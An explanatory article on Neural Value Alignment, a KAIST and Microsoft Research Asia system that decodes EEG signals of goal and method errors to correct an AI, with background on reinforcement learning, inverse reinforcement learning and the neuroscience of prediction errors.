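# Neural Value Alignment: the KAIST and Microsoft system that reads brain signals to tell an AI what it got wrong

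## What KAIST and Microsoft announced

Neural Value Alignment (NVA) is a brain–computer interface that uses a person's brain activity to correct an AI system that has misunderstood them. Researchers at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, South Korea, developed it with Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA). The person wears electrodes on the scalp and watches the AI work. When the AI does something unwanted or unexpected, the person's brain reacts within a fraction of a second. A trained model called the decoder classifies the reaction as a response to a wrong goal or a wrong method, and the AI then changes that goal or method.

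Suppose someone picks up a cup near a household robot. The robot's software infers that the person is thirsty, and the robot fetches a bottle of water. If the person wanted to give the cup to a guest, the robot has made a goal error. If the person was thirsty but expected the robot to fill the cup at the tap, it has made a method error. Without NVA, the person has to speak up, and a plain "no" wouldn't tell the robot which error it had made. KAIST used the ambiguity of picking up a cup, though not the robot, to explain the problem in its release of 11 September 2026. The researchers call the brain's response to a wrong goal a reward prediction error (RPE) and its response to a wrong method a state prediction error (SPE), both terms from the theory of learning.

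The team recorded brain activity from people watching an AI perform tasks and used those recordings to build its decoder. The team used simulations to test the correction algorithm, which acts on the decoder's output.

### The project and the people

The name "Neural value alignment" predates the results. The curriculum vitae of Sang Wan Lee, who leads the KAIST side, lists a $40,000 grant under that title from Microsoft Research Asia in 2023, and the news page of Lee's KAIST lab dates the official start of the joint project to 7 June 2023. The grant was small by the lab's standards. An award from Korea's science ministry that began the same year is worth nearly $1.8 million.

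Lee's students had already started on the idea. In a February 2023 master's thesis, *Prediction error decoding from EEG signals in a realistic environment*, Myeong Hyeon Kim (2023) tried to detect both kinds of prediction error in brain recordings. The master's thesis of Xu (2023), dated August of that year, outlines much of NVA, including a robot moving on a grid, a decoder for the two errors and a simulation of how the robot could adapt. It was finished two months after the official start, so it presumably rests on work that began before then. In February 2025 RLDM, a conference on reinforcement learning and decision making, accepted an abstract from the lab with "Neural value alignment" in its title.

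*IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* published the full paper, "Neural Value Alignment: Human–AI Collaboration Under Goal–Action Ambiguity", online in August 2026, and KAIST announced it on 11 September. KAIST's release described an AI that corrects itself "in real time". That fairly describes the algorithm's purpose, but the evidence KAIST gave for the correction step came from simulations, in which the method adapted faster than competing methods. KAIST gave no figure for the decoder's accuracy.

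Uko (2026), in *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent*, covered the system for the technology site New Atlas on 4 October. On 20 October, Yansen Wang presented MSRA's brain–computer interface research at its Korea Day in Microsoft's Seoul office. Mi-jeong Kim (2026), in *뇌 신호 이해부터 장기 기억까지* ("From understanding brain signals to long-term memory"), reported on the event for ZDNet Korea and described the work with KAIST without using the name NVA. Kim also mentioned a joint study of thinking strategies with 26 participants, which may or may not be the same experiment.

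Xin Xu, now a doctoral student in KAIST's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, is the paper's first author. Lee, who led the collaboration, trained as an electrical engineer and then worked at MIT and Caltech. Lee's group, the Brain x Machine Intelligence Lab, studies how the prefrontal cortex divides control of behaviour among several learning systems, which helps explain why the project looks for two error signals where most earlier work looked for one. The MSRA researchers were Wang, Dongqi Han and Dongsheng Li. Wang is a senior researcher in Shanghai who works on decoding brain recordings, and Li manages MSRA's research there on AI and brain science. KAIST did not say who did which part.

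The funder named in the release is the Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation (IITP), a Korean agency that distributes Ministry of Science and ICT funds. IITP has a programme for joint research with Microsoft Research, which KAIST credited for another paper from Lee's lab in early 2026. *Neural Value Alignment*, a project page by Ha, a postdoctoral researcher at KAIST, also describes a joint proposal between Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) and IITP, and dates the work from March 2023. NVA therefore appears to have grown from a small corporate grant into a publicly funded project with a corporate partner.

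### What the electrodes pick up

NVA relies on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The voltages are typically tens of millionths of a volt. A single nerve cell's signal is much too weak to detect, so EEG records the combined signal of many thousands of cells active together in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

Researchers can use EEG to follow a reaction millisecond by millisecond, because the electric field reaches the scalp almost instantly and the equipment samples it hundreds of times a second or more. EEG is poor at showing where in the brain the activity occurs. The skull and the tissue around it smear the field, so a source in one place shows up at many electrodes. Different arrangements of sources can also produce the same pattern on the scalp, and structures deep in the brain contribute little to the signal.

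The recordings are also noisy. *Where AI meets neuroscience*, Microsoft Research Asia's profile of Wang, lists problems including eye movements, muscle activity and differences between people, which often stop a system that works for one user from working for another. Li made the same point in an interview on 26 October with Mi-jeong Kim (2026), *MS연구소 "사람과 협력하는 AI 개발…뇌과학·사회과학서 답 찾아"*, and added that measuring devices differ too. According to Li, EEG models detect seizures and classify sleep stages fairly accurately, but guess a letter that someone is imagining only slightly better than chance.

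Researchers usually find the brain's response to an event by repeating the event many times and averaging the recordings. The result is an event-related potential (ERP), the part of the EEG that occurs at a fixed time relative to the event. If the response is 5 microvolts high and the unrelated background activity has a standard deviation of 20 microvolts, the response is too small to see in a single recording. Averaging over $N$ repetitions leaves the response unchanged and divides the background's standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$, so 100 repetitions reduce it to 2 microvolts and make the response visible.

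An error-related potential (ErrP) is an ERP that appears when a person makes or notices an error. It also appears when a person watches a machine make a mistake, which makes it interesting for AI. Getting a clean average takes many repetitions, but a robot that has just fetched the wrong object can't keep repeating the mistake. NVA therefore needs single-trial decoding, in which the decoder classifies the reaction to one event from one noisy stretch of EEG.

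### Commands and reactions

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns measured brain activity into input for a computer. Many BCIs take commands, which the user gives by deliberately producing a particular brain state. Wang's group at Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) has built one for typing. Because imagined letter shapes are hard to detect, users imagine something else for each letter, such as a body movement or a piece of mental arithmetic, and the software translates it back into the letter. MSRA reports 30–40% accuracy across 36 options (26 letters and 10 digits) with portable equipment. Random guessing would give just under 3%, so the method clearly works, but it makes too many errors for practical writing.

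NVA is a passive BCI. It uses a reaction that occurs anyway while the user watches, so the user issues no commands and has nothing to practise. Myeong Hyeon Kim argued that BCI research had concentrated on brain activity related to movement, which carries information about which muscles move and how, but may be a poor guide to the intentions and expectations behind the movement. NVA instead uses prediction errors, which are closer to these. A prediction error arises only because the person expected something, so in principle it carries information about the expectation.

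The drawback is that the computer receives a judgement of what the AI has just done but no instruction about what to do next, so something else has to turn that judgement into better behaviour. In the interview with Mi-jeong Kim, Li said that the BCI estimates the person's intention and state, and a reinforcement learning model uses the estimate to learn how to cooperate. Li also said that the combination can improve joint performance even when the system gets some of the person's intentions wrong.

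### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses rewards to teach an agent which actions lead to valued outcomes. A robot on a grid of squares, the setting of Xu's thesis, illustrates the terms. The state is the agent's current situation, here the square the robot is on. An action is something the agent can do, here a step to a neighbouring square. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action, perhaps 10 for reaching a target square and 0 for every other step. The policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state.

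The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward after the next action, $r_2$ is the reward after the action following that, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the policy takes the robot to the target in three steps, the value of the robot's current square is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. Training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to higher value.

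Neuroscientists also use RL to model human learning. Xu starts from the finding that people judge actions, their own or someone else's, by comparing what they expected with what they observe. NVA therefore uses RL both as a method for the AI and as a theory of what happens in the person watching it.

An ordinary ErrP can already serve as a reward. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a decoder estimates the probability $p$ that the observer judged the agent's latest action to be a mistake. The agent receives a bonus if $p$ is below one half and a penalty if it is above, with confident estimates counting for more than doubtful ones. The researchers combine this with the task's own sparse rewards in a weighted sum, and for nearly all their subjects the agent learned faster than it did from the sparse rewards alone. But the feedback is one number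 on a scale from good to bad. It would discourage the robot with the water bottle from fetching the bottle, without indicating whether the robot should look for another goal or another way to the same one. NVA's decoder is supposed to make that distinction.

### A narrow sense of "value alignment"

In this project, "value alignment" means that the AI's behaviour matches what one person wants in one task, both the goal and the preferred way of reaching it. Xu describes alignment at the level of both goals and actions. *Neural computations for brain machine interface applications* (Kang, Khorasani, Flint and colleagues, 2023), an editorial with Lee as corresponding author, explains the thinking behind the term. It treats the human and the machine as two learners working on a task together in a closed loop, and proposes putting a computational model of the person's thinking, such as an RL model,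 inside the loop so that both have less to learn. "Value" here is close to the quantity $V$ above.

Most people who write about AI alignment mean something much broader. *Desired behaviors*, a history of the idea, cites the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 as an early instance. These asked for highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviours "align with human values throughout their operation". That covers honesty, fairness, the interests of people who are not present, and the conduct of systems far more capable than a robot on a grid. Microsoft Research Asia also uses the phrase in this broader sense. For its Global AI Values Challenge, open until August 2026, it invited researchers to examine what an AI should do when honesty conflicts with kindness. In the interview where Li described the EEG work, a colleague, Xiaoyuan Yi, talked about AI models that lean towards Western norms and may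 offend users elsewhere.

NVA does not test whether a goal is good, so a decoder that worked perfectly would help a burglar's robot as readily as a nurse's. Some researchers would not call it value alignment. *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper on AI in robots, separates modelling a user's intent from value alignment, which it reserves for the rules on what a system ought to do. Its example is a robot that makes and delivers a banana milkshake and has to weigh the user's preferences against health, safety and cost. In that scheme, NVA belongs almost entirely with the user's preferences.

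## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

Goal–action ambiguity means that one action can serve several goals and several actions can lead to one goal. In KAIST's examples, a person who picks up a cup may want to drink from it or hand it to someone else, and a thirsty person may reach for the cup, pick up a water bottle or ask someone to bring a drink. An AI can therefore misjudge why the person picked up the cup, or correctly infer thirst but get the water from the wrong place.

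### Working backwards from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a standard way to infer what someone wants from what they do. Given a person's actions, it searches for a reward that would make those actions the best choice, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and searches for the actions that earn the most of it. For example, if a person walks past the fridge and the coffee machine to the tap, a reward of 10 for water and 0 for milk and coffee would explain the route.

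Many different rewards can make the same observed behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and met it in all three of the algorithms they derived for inferring rewards from behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons for it. First, a reward that is the same for everything makes all behaviour optimal. Second, doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged. Third, some behaviour is the best choice under two quite different rewards, as when someone picks up a cup either to drink from it or to serve a guest. Only the third should worry the designer of a household robot, who can assume that the person wants something and doesn't need to know the absolute size of the rewards.

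Rewards can also differ in less obvious ways and still produce the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued these differences. One long-known kind, potential shaping, turns a reward $R_1$ into a new reward $R_2$ with the help of any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state (and zero to states where the task ends):

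$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before action $a$, $s'$ is the state after it and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\Phi$ is 5 for the square in front of the tap and 0 elsewhere. The new reward adds a bonus for stepping onto that square and a matching penalty for stepping off it. Over a whole route the extra terms cancel, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting square. The best route therefore stays the same, and no amount of watching the person would show which reward was the real one.

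This ambiguity is often harmless, because a robot that plans in the same kitchen will find the same best actions with either reward. Problems arise when the robot uses the learned reward somewhere else. Skalse and colleagues proved that, under another kind of ambiguity that affects a very broad class of data, the data put essentially no constraint on the learned reward wherever actions have different consequences than before.

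*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that an infinite set of rewards fits a person's behaviour in any single task. Watching the same person in several tasks solves this only if the observer knows how well the person pursues what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behaviour into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which covers all the person's skill and bias in turning $R$ into actions. With a suitable planner, any reward fits any behaviour. Someone who walks to the tap could be a competent person who wants water, or a person who wants to avoid water and always chooses the worst action for that goal. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd explanations are simpler still.

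Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about people that no amount of behaviour can supply. For a household robot, the assumption that people mostly go after what they want seems safe enough. It rules out the person who is trying to avoid water, but not the guest.

### Two goals and one action

Since behaviour rarely singles out one goal, an AI can keep a probability for each and update these with Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that the person wants to drink and 0.5 that they want to serve a guest, and that a person with either goal picks up the cup with probability 0.6. When the AI sees the person pick up the cup, its new probability for drinking is

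$$P(\text{drink}\mid\text{cup}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

The result becomes the starting point for the next observation, so a second observation gives 0.5 again. After $n$ observations, every term contains the factor $0.6^n$, which cancels. A better camera or a longer recording of the same action wouldn't change the result.

What moves the belief is the ratio between the two probabilities. If a person serving a guest picked up the cup with probability 0.3, one sighting would raise the probability of drinking to two thirds, and five would raise it to 97%. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, turn this into a condition on the human's behaviour. If $\hat\theta$ is what the person really wants and $\theta$ is any alternative, then

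$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \log \frac{\pi_H(a_t \mid \hat\theta)}{\pi_H(a_t \mid \theta)} \to \infty$$

where $\pi_H(a_t \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a person who wanted $\theta$ would take the action seen at time $t$. In the cup example every term is $\log(0.6/0.6) = 0$, and the sum never gets off the ground.

After picking up a cup in the kitchen, a person will drink or walk over to a guest, and either action shows what they wanted the cup for. So a robot can often find out what the person wants by waiting, but by then the person has done most of the job. The wait can also be long. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, point out that pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, and that assembling a chair looks much like assembling a stool.

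One goal can also lead to several different actions, and this half of the ambiguity is easier to miss. Ghose and colleagues' robot calculates how likely an action is under each goal by averaging over a set of plausible ways to reach that goal. This stops it from ruling out thirst because the person went to the tap instead of the fridge. But the robot infers only goals, so it can become certain that the person is thirsty without learning which source of water they prefer.

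Their robot also assumes that the goal stays the same throughout the task. If each action favours one goal by two to one, the odds after ten actions are 1,024 to 1. A person who then changes their mind needs ten equally strong actions in the other direction to bring the odds back to even. KAIST simulated a sudden change of goal like this, and a model with both brain signals adapted faster than one that used observed behaviour alone. KAIST didn't say in its release how much faster.

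### A person who tries to be understood

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with this approach. If a robot inferred the reward of someone who drinks coffee every morning and adopted it as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. And someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never learns where the spare beans are.

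Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity $\theta$ that only the human knows, and the robot holds a probability distribution over it. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming teaching or learning as a separate aim.

In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who thought only about this turn would make two staples. The robot would infer that $\theta$ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one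 of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first turn but gains 4.1 on the second. Making one of each as a signal to the robot gives a higher total whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a navigation task on a grid with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The robot estimated the reward better when the simulated human chose an instructive route than when the human took the most rewarding one. Teaching this way would be harder for real people. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, points out that the teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, so a plain demonstration could be easier.

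### What it costs to break the tie

Asking the person what they want is probably the best solution for a single cup, but it gets tiresome in longer tasks. A request for oatmeal leaves open whether to use milk or water, which toppings to add and in what order to do things. A robot could ask about all of it, but answering might take the person as much effort as making the oatmeal.

BALI, a method for cooking robots, rations its questions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, measure the robot's uncertainty by the entropy $H = -\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$, where $p(g)$ is its probability for goal $g$. With $n$ plausible goals, the robot asks when

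$$H > C_q(t)\,\log n$$

The interruption cost $C_q(t)$ is highest just after a question, then falls linearly to a minimum. When two goals each have a probability of 0.5, $H$ equals $\log 2$, so the robot asks as soon as the cost is below 1. When the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it waits until the cost is below about 0.47. The robot still needs an answer, which some people with disabilities and anyone in the middle of another conversation are not in a position to give.

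Explicit correction comes after the mistake and requires an extra command or action from the user every time. The user also has to notice the mistake and work out how to describe it.

A robot can also act so that the person's next action reveals their goal. Ghose and colleagues (2026) have the robot look for "critical decision points", states where people with different goals would do different things. The robot adds up the disagreement between the predicted actions for every pair of goals. It then plans its own actions to bring the person to a state where the total is high, while still making progress on the task. In a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals, the robot identified the goal earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with. The person doesn't have to answer any questions, but the robot chooses some of its actions to learn the goal, and the person may have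 preferred a different order of work.

These methods also need a list of possible goals. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) criticises goal-inference systems for requiring someone to supply a complete list, along with past actions labelled with the correct goals. Systems that only predict the person's next action do not need the list, but they do not identify the purpose behind the action. BALI avoids a fixed list by having a language model propose goals as the task goes on.

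With an implicit signal such as NVA's, the user pays by wearing electrodes and by putting up with whatever the decoder gets wrong.

### How well behaviour-based methods work

An AI can infer much of what a person wants from their behaviour when their actions are informative. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* (2025) helps people build houses in the game Minecraft, where there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. It works out the shape of a roof from the blocks a person has placed and finishes it while the person builds something else. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Despite the number of possible goals, this problem is much easier than the cup because each block narrows down the design.

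Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, tried a different approach, in which the AI models what the person thinks the AI is trying to do. They began by having 190 people each play 30 games that involved walking to a square on an 8-by-8 grid. A model that assumed everyone played optimally, by taking the shortest path, predicted 45% of their moves, while a neural network trained on the players' own moves predicted 79%.

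In the main experiment, 400 people each played with one of five AI partners. The two players couldn't talk, and they scored when both reached matching goals. The AI that modelled its partner's beliefs did significantly better than the other four. In simulations, though, its advantage depended on the partner. When the partner tried to read the AI's intentions, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for an AI that modelled only behaviour. When the partner didn't try, it scored lower than the simpler AI, 0.58 compared with 0.63.

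Li and colleagues modified CIRL so that it no longer assumes the human knows exactly what the robot believes. Their simulated human estimates the robot's beliefs from its actions and acts on that estimate. In a cooking game, they varied how reliably the human picked the best action. With the most reliable human, the estimate matched the robot's actual beliefs after about 80 steps. With two less reliable humans it took about 140 and 260 steps, and with a nearly random one the estimate never settled. However, the robot learned the true preference better from the second most reliable human than from the most reliable one. A real person is unlikely to go through 80 steps to teach a robot which dish they want.

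A brain signal could improve on this mainly by arriving early and differing between the goals. Suppose the robot brings water, and its decoder reports a goal error 70% of the time if the person wanted the cup for a guest and 30% of the time if they were thirsty. These invented figures describe a mediocre decoder, but a single error report would raise the probability that the cup was for a guest from 0.5 to 0.7, which seeing the cup repeatedly could not do. With ten possible goals, the same report would make one less likely without changing the relative probabilities of the other nine.

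The robot also has to act before the person can react, and the person has to understand what it is doing, which they may not. Yu and colleagues showed 300 people short sequences of an AI's moves and asked which of two goals it was heading for. Those who watched an AI whose moves weren't chosen to make its goal clear were right only 55–60% of the time.

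## Two kinds of prediction error in the brain

NVA takes its two signals from a theory that people learn by constantly predicting what will happen next and revising their expectations when a prediction fails. In this theory, people predict both what the next situation will be and how good it will be, and each prediction has its own error.

### The two formulas

The reward prediction error (RPE) is about value. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, give its most common form:

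$$\text{RPE} = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value the person expected from the old situation, $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s')$ is the value of the new situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The RPE is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. Someone who expects a drink worth 1, gets one worth 0.4 and expects no further reward has an RPE of −0.6.

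The state prediction error (SPE) is about probability:

$$\text{SPE} = 1 - T(s,a,s')$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability the person assigned to reaching situation $s'$ after action $a$ in situation $s$. The SPE is 0 for a result they were sure of and 1 for a result they thought impossible. The formula doesn't include reward, so finding a banknote and losing one have the same SPE if the person thought them equally unlikely.

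Everyday events seldom produce only one of the two errors. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* (2022), a review of research on eating, explains the errors using a morning coffee. A free doughnut with the coffee gives a positive RPE, decaffeinated coffee gives a negative one, and a café that is closed for maintenance gives an SPE. But the closed café also leaves the customer without coffee, which gives a negative RPE, and the decaf was presumably unexpected, which would give an SPE.

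The two errors drive different ways of learning. In model-free learning, a person keeps something like a score for each action in each situation, and every RPE moves the score up or down. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) explains that these scores are quick to use but slow to change, because they carry no information about why an action works. If someone moves the glasses to another cupboard, a model-free learner keeps reaching for the old one until enough failures have lowered its score.

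A model-based learner builds a map of which actions lead where, then searches through it to plan ahead. If told that the glasses have moved, it goes straight to the new cupboard. After each step, the learner uses the SPE to update its map. It raises the probability of what just happened by a fraction $\eta$ of the SPE and multiplies the probabilities of the alternatives by $1-\eta$. Suppose two results seem equally likely and $\eta$ is 0.21. The first time one of them occurs, the SPE is 0.5 and that result's probability rises to 0.605. The next SPE is 0.395 if the same result occurs again and 0.605 if the other one does.

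### Finding both errors in a scanner

That value of $\eta$ comes from the experiment that first separated the two errors in the human brain. In *States versus Rewards*, Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010) scanned students at Caltech with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and analysed the results of 18 of them. In each trial, a participant saw an abstract image, pressed a left or right button, saw a second image, pressed again and reached one of three outcomes. The result of each press was probabilistic, so the same press could lead to different images.

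The first session of 80 trials involved no money, and the researchers told participants which buttons to press. The RPE was therefore zero throughout, but the images could still surprise participants. The researchers then revealed that the three outcomes were worth 0, 10 and 25 cents. In the second session, also of 80 trials, participants chose freely and kept what they won.

A purely model-free learner would have learned nothing from the first session and would have guessed at the start of the second, but 13 of the 18 participants made the better choice on their first free trial. With so few people, that result only just passes the usual test for statistical significance. For a stronger check, the researchers shuffled the order of each participant's first-session trials 1,000 times and refitted their learning model. The real order explained the later choices better than 99.6% of the shuffled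 orders did, so people had learned from the particular sequence they saw.

The researchers calculated an RPE and an SPE for every trial and looked for brain areas where activity rose and fell with them. The RPE matched activity in the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The SPE matched activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex and around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of the head, even in the session without money. Participants with a stronger SPE signal in the right parietal area made better choices at the start of the second session, with a correlation of 0.57.

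These areas might simply respond to anything that catches a person's attention. Gläscher and colleagues reasoned that unexpected money should attract more attention than an unexpected picture, so they compared the SPE with the size of the RPE, ignoring its sign. The SPE explained activity in part of the parietal area significantly better. They accepted that their design couldn't fully rule out attention.

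The task was designed to separate the two errors, but the calculated RPE and SPE still had an average correlation of −0.37 in the second session. Bigger surprises tended to come with worse results, presumably because people chose the buttons they thought most likely to bring a reward. The two errors would be much harder to separate with a household robot.

*Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* (2021) repeated the basic finding in 28 people, with the RPE again in the ventral striatum and the SPE in the insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. But in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues found that the signal in the ventral striatum, which they had expected to be purely model-free, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in about the proportions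 that best explained people's choices. The value a person expects can therefore depend on their map of the task.

The RPE may not be a single signal either. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* (Colas, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) found evidence of two errors in the striatum, one for the value of a situation and another for the value of an action. This complicates the use of value as a sign of the goal, since people can also value or dislike a method.

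### How Lee's laboratory came to use both

If people learn in two ways, something must determine which one guides the next action. Gläscher and colleagues found that a mixture of the two best fit people's choices, with the model-based share starting at 0.63 and halving about every eight trials. Their result described this shift but didn't explain what caused it.

Sang Wan Lee, who now leads the KAIST side of NVA, worked on an explanation with John O'Doherty, one of the researchers from that study. In *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) proposed that the brain gives more control to whichever system has been making more reliable predictions. They found activity reflecting each system's reliability, and the comparison between the two, in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, which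 is at the very front of the brain. When the comparison favoured the model-based system, these regions seemed to hold back the areas responsible for model-free values.

*Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024), which applies the same model to obsessive-compulsive disorder, describes the calculation. The model estimates how uncertain the model-based predictions are from the history of SPEs, and how uncertain the model-free predictions are from the recent sizes of the RPEs, whether positive or negative. If someone keeps rearranging the kitchen cupboards, the SPEs stay large, the map looks unreliable and habit gains control. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019), a study by Lee and O'Doherty's groups, examined how the complexity of a task affects the balance between model-based and model-free control.

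Lee's group had therefore spent years calculating both errors trial by trial before NVA began. The theory also gives a reason to expect both errors in the same person at the same time, because the brain must keep two records of errors at least partly separate to compare them. But the people in these experiments were lying in a scanner and learning to earn money for themselves.

### Whether EEG can tell them apart

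fMRI is too slow for correcting a robot. The scanner in Gläscher and colleagues' study took 2.73 seconds to record each image of the brain, and the signal it measures lags behind brain activity by several seconds. EEG is fast enough, but it is poor at locating activity, and location was what made the fMRI result convincing. The ventral striatum is too deep to contribute much to EEG, while the areas that followed the SPE are in the cortex. EEG should therefore pick up the SPE more directly and detect the RPE mainly through its effects on the cortex.

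EEG researchers have long known of two responses that look like candidates for signals of reward prediction error (RPE) and state prediction error (SPE). The feedback-related negativity (FRN) is a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the scalp, roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds after bad news. The P3 is a slower rise, at about 300 to 600 milliseconds, that follows surprising events, including some unrelated to the task. The evidence does not neatly match the FRN to RPE and the P3 to SPE.

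For *Spatiotemporal neural characterization of prediction error valence and surprise during reward learning* (2017), Fouragnan, Queirazza and colleagues recorded EEG and fMRI simultaneously from 20 people. Participants chose between symbols and had to notice when the best one changed. The best symbol gave a reward 70% of the time, and the others 30%. The researchers looked for two parts of the reward prediction error (RPE): valence, which is whether the result was better or worse than expected, and surprise, which is how far it was from the expectation in either direction.

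Both parts showed up in single trials, at almost the same time. The valence signal that mattered for learning peaked on average 308 milliseconds after the result and the surprise signal at 320, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their patterns across the scalp looked different. The fMRI data linked valence mainly to areas involved in reward and surprise mainly to areas involved in attention. A decoder could therefore separate them by comparing electrodes, but not by timing.

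The EEG valence signal distinguished good from bad but did not grow with the size of the error. Fouragnan and colleagues took this to mean that the full RPE, with both sign and size, comes largely from deeper brain structures. NVA could still use the valence signal, since it only has to detect whether the goal was wrong, not by how much. The surprise signal did grow with the size of the error, but on single trials its correlation with the calculated value was only 0.31.

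*Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing* (Hoy, Steiner and Knight, 2021) raises a more serious problem. Its 32 participants tried to press a button exactly one second after a cue. The researchers adjusted the permitted margin so that people won about 83% of the time in easy blocks and 18% in hard ones. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the expected value was about 0.65 in an easy block and −0.64 in a hard one. A loss in an easy block gave a reward prediction error (RPE) of about −1.65, and a win in a hard block gave about 1.64. Surprising losses and surprising wins were about equally common, so the task separates an outcome's valence from how surprising it was.

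When the researchers analysed wins and losses separately, they found two responses, each of which followed only the size of the reward prediction error (RPE). Surprising losses produced a larger negative response at the front of the head, and surprising wins produced a larger positive response further back. The first analysis had pooled wins and losses. In it, the voltage at the front of the scalp followed both the sign and size of the RPE at 216 milliseconds, and the voltage further back followed only its size at 308 milliseconds. The earlier effect was an artifact of pooling. The two responses overlapped in time and had opposite signs, so together they looked like a single signal that tracked outcomes from very bad to very good.

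A decoder could still learn to recognise a loss without any single signal that represents the RPE, because losses and wins produce different responses, in different places and at different frequencies. But successful decoding would be poor evidence that the brain response is an RPE.

In both studies, "surprise" mostly meant the size of the RPE, which isn't the SPE. A robot that takes an unexpected route to the right drink causes a large SPE but almost no RPE. Hoy and colleagues also included how often each outcome occurred, which is closer to the SPE. On a random 12% of trials, they gave neutral feedback worth 0. In an easy block, this was about as rare as a loss, but its RPE was less than half as large. Rarity had a separate effect, a late positive response at the front of the scalp that was stable across wins and losses. This is encouraging for NVA, although every outcome in the task still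 had some bearing on success.

### Reactions to a machine's mistakes

In those experiments people reacted to the results of their own actions, whereas a person using NVA reacts to what a machine does. *Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring* (Czeszumski, Gert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier EEG studies that found different responses to correct and incorrect movements of a robot arm.

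In their own experiment, 12 participants each held one end of a tablet while another person or a robot held the other. The partners guided a virtual ball around a circular track, and the software knocked it off course every few seconds. The response over the front and middle of the scalp was stronger with the robot than with the human, which suggests that a machine partner doesn't dampen the reaction. However, the software caused these errors, so the experiment can't show how people react when the robot itself gets something wrong. The ball also moved faster and strayed further with human partners, which the researchers tried to correct for in their analysis.

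Having something at stake may matter more than who made the mistake. *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents* (Musco, Sacheli and colleagues, 2025) scanned 24 people with fMRI as they took turns playing notes with a partner. Participants believed the partner was human in some blocks and a computer in others, but the same script controlled both. In one condition, the two notes formed a shared melody, and a wrong note from the partner lost the participant a point. In the other, each player had a separate note, and the partner's mistakes were irrelevant.

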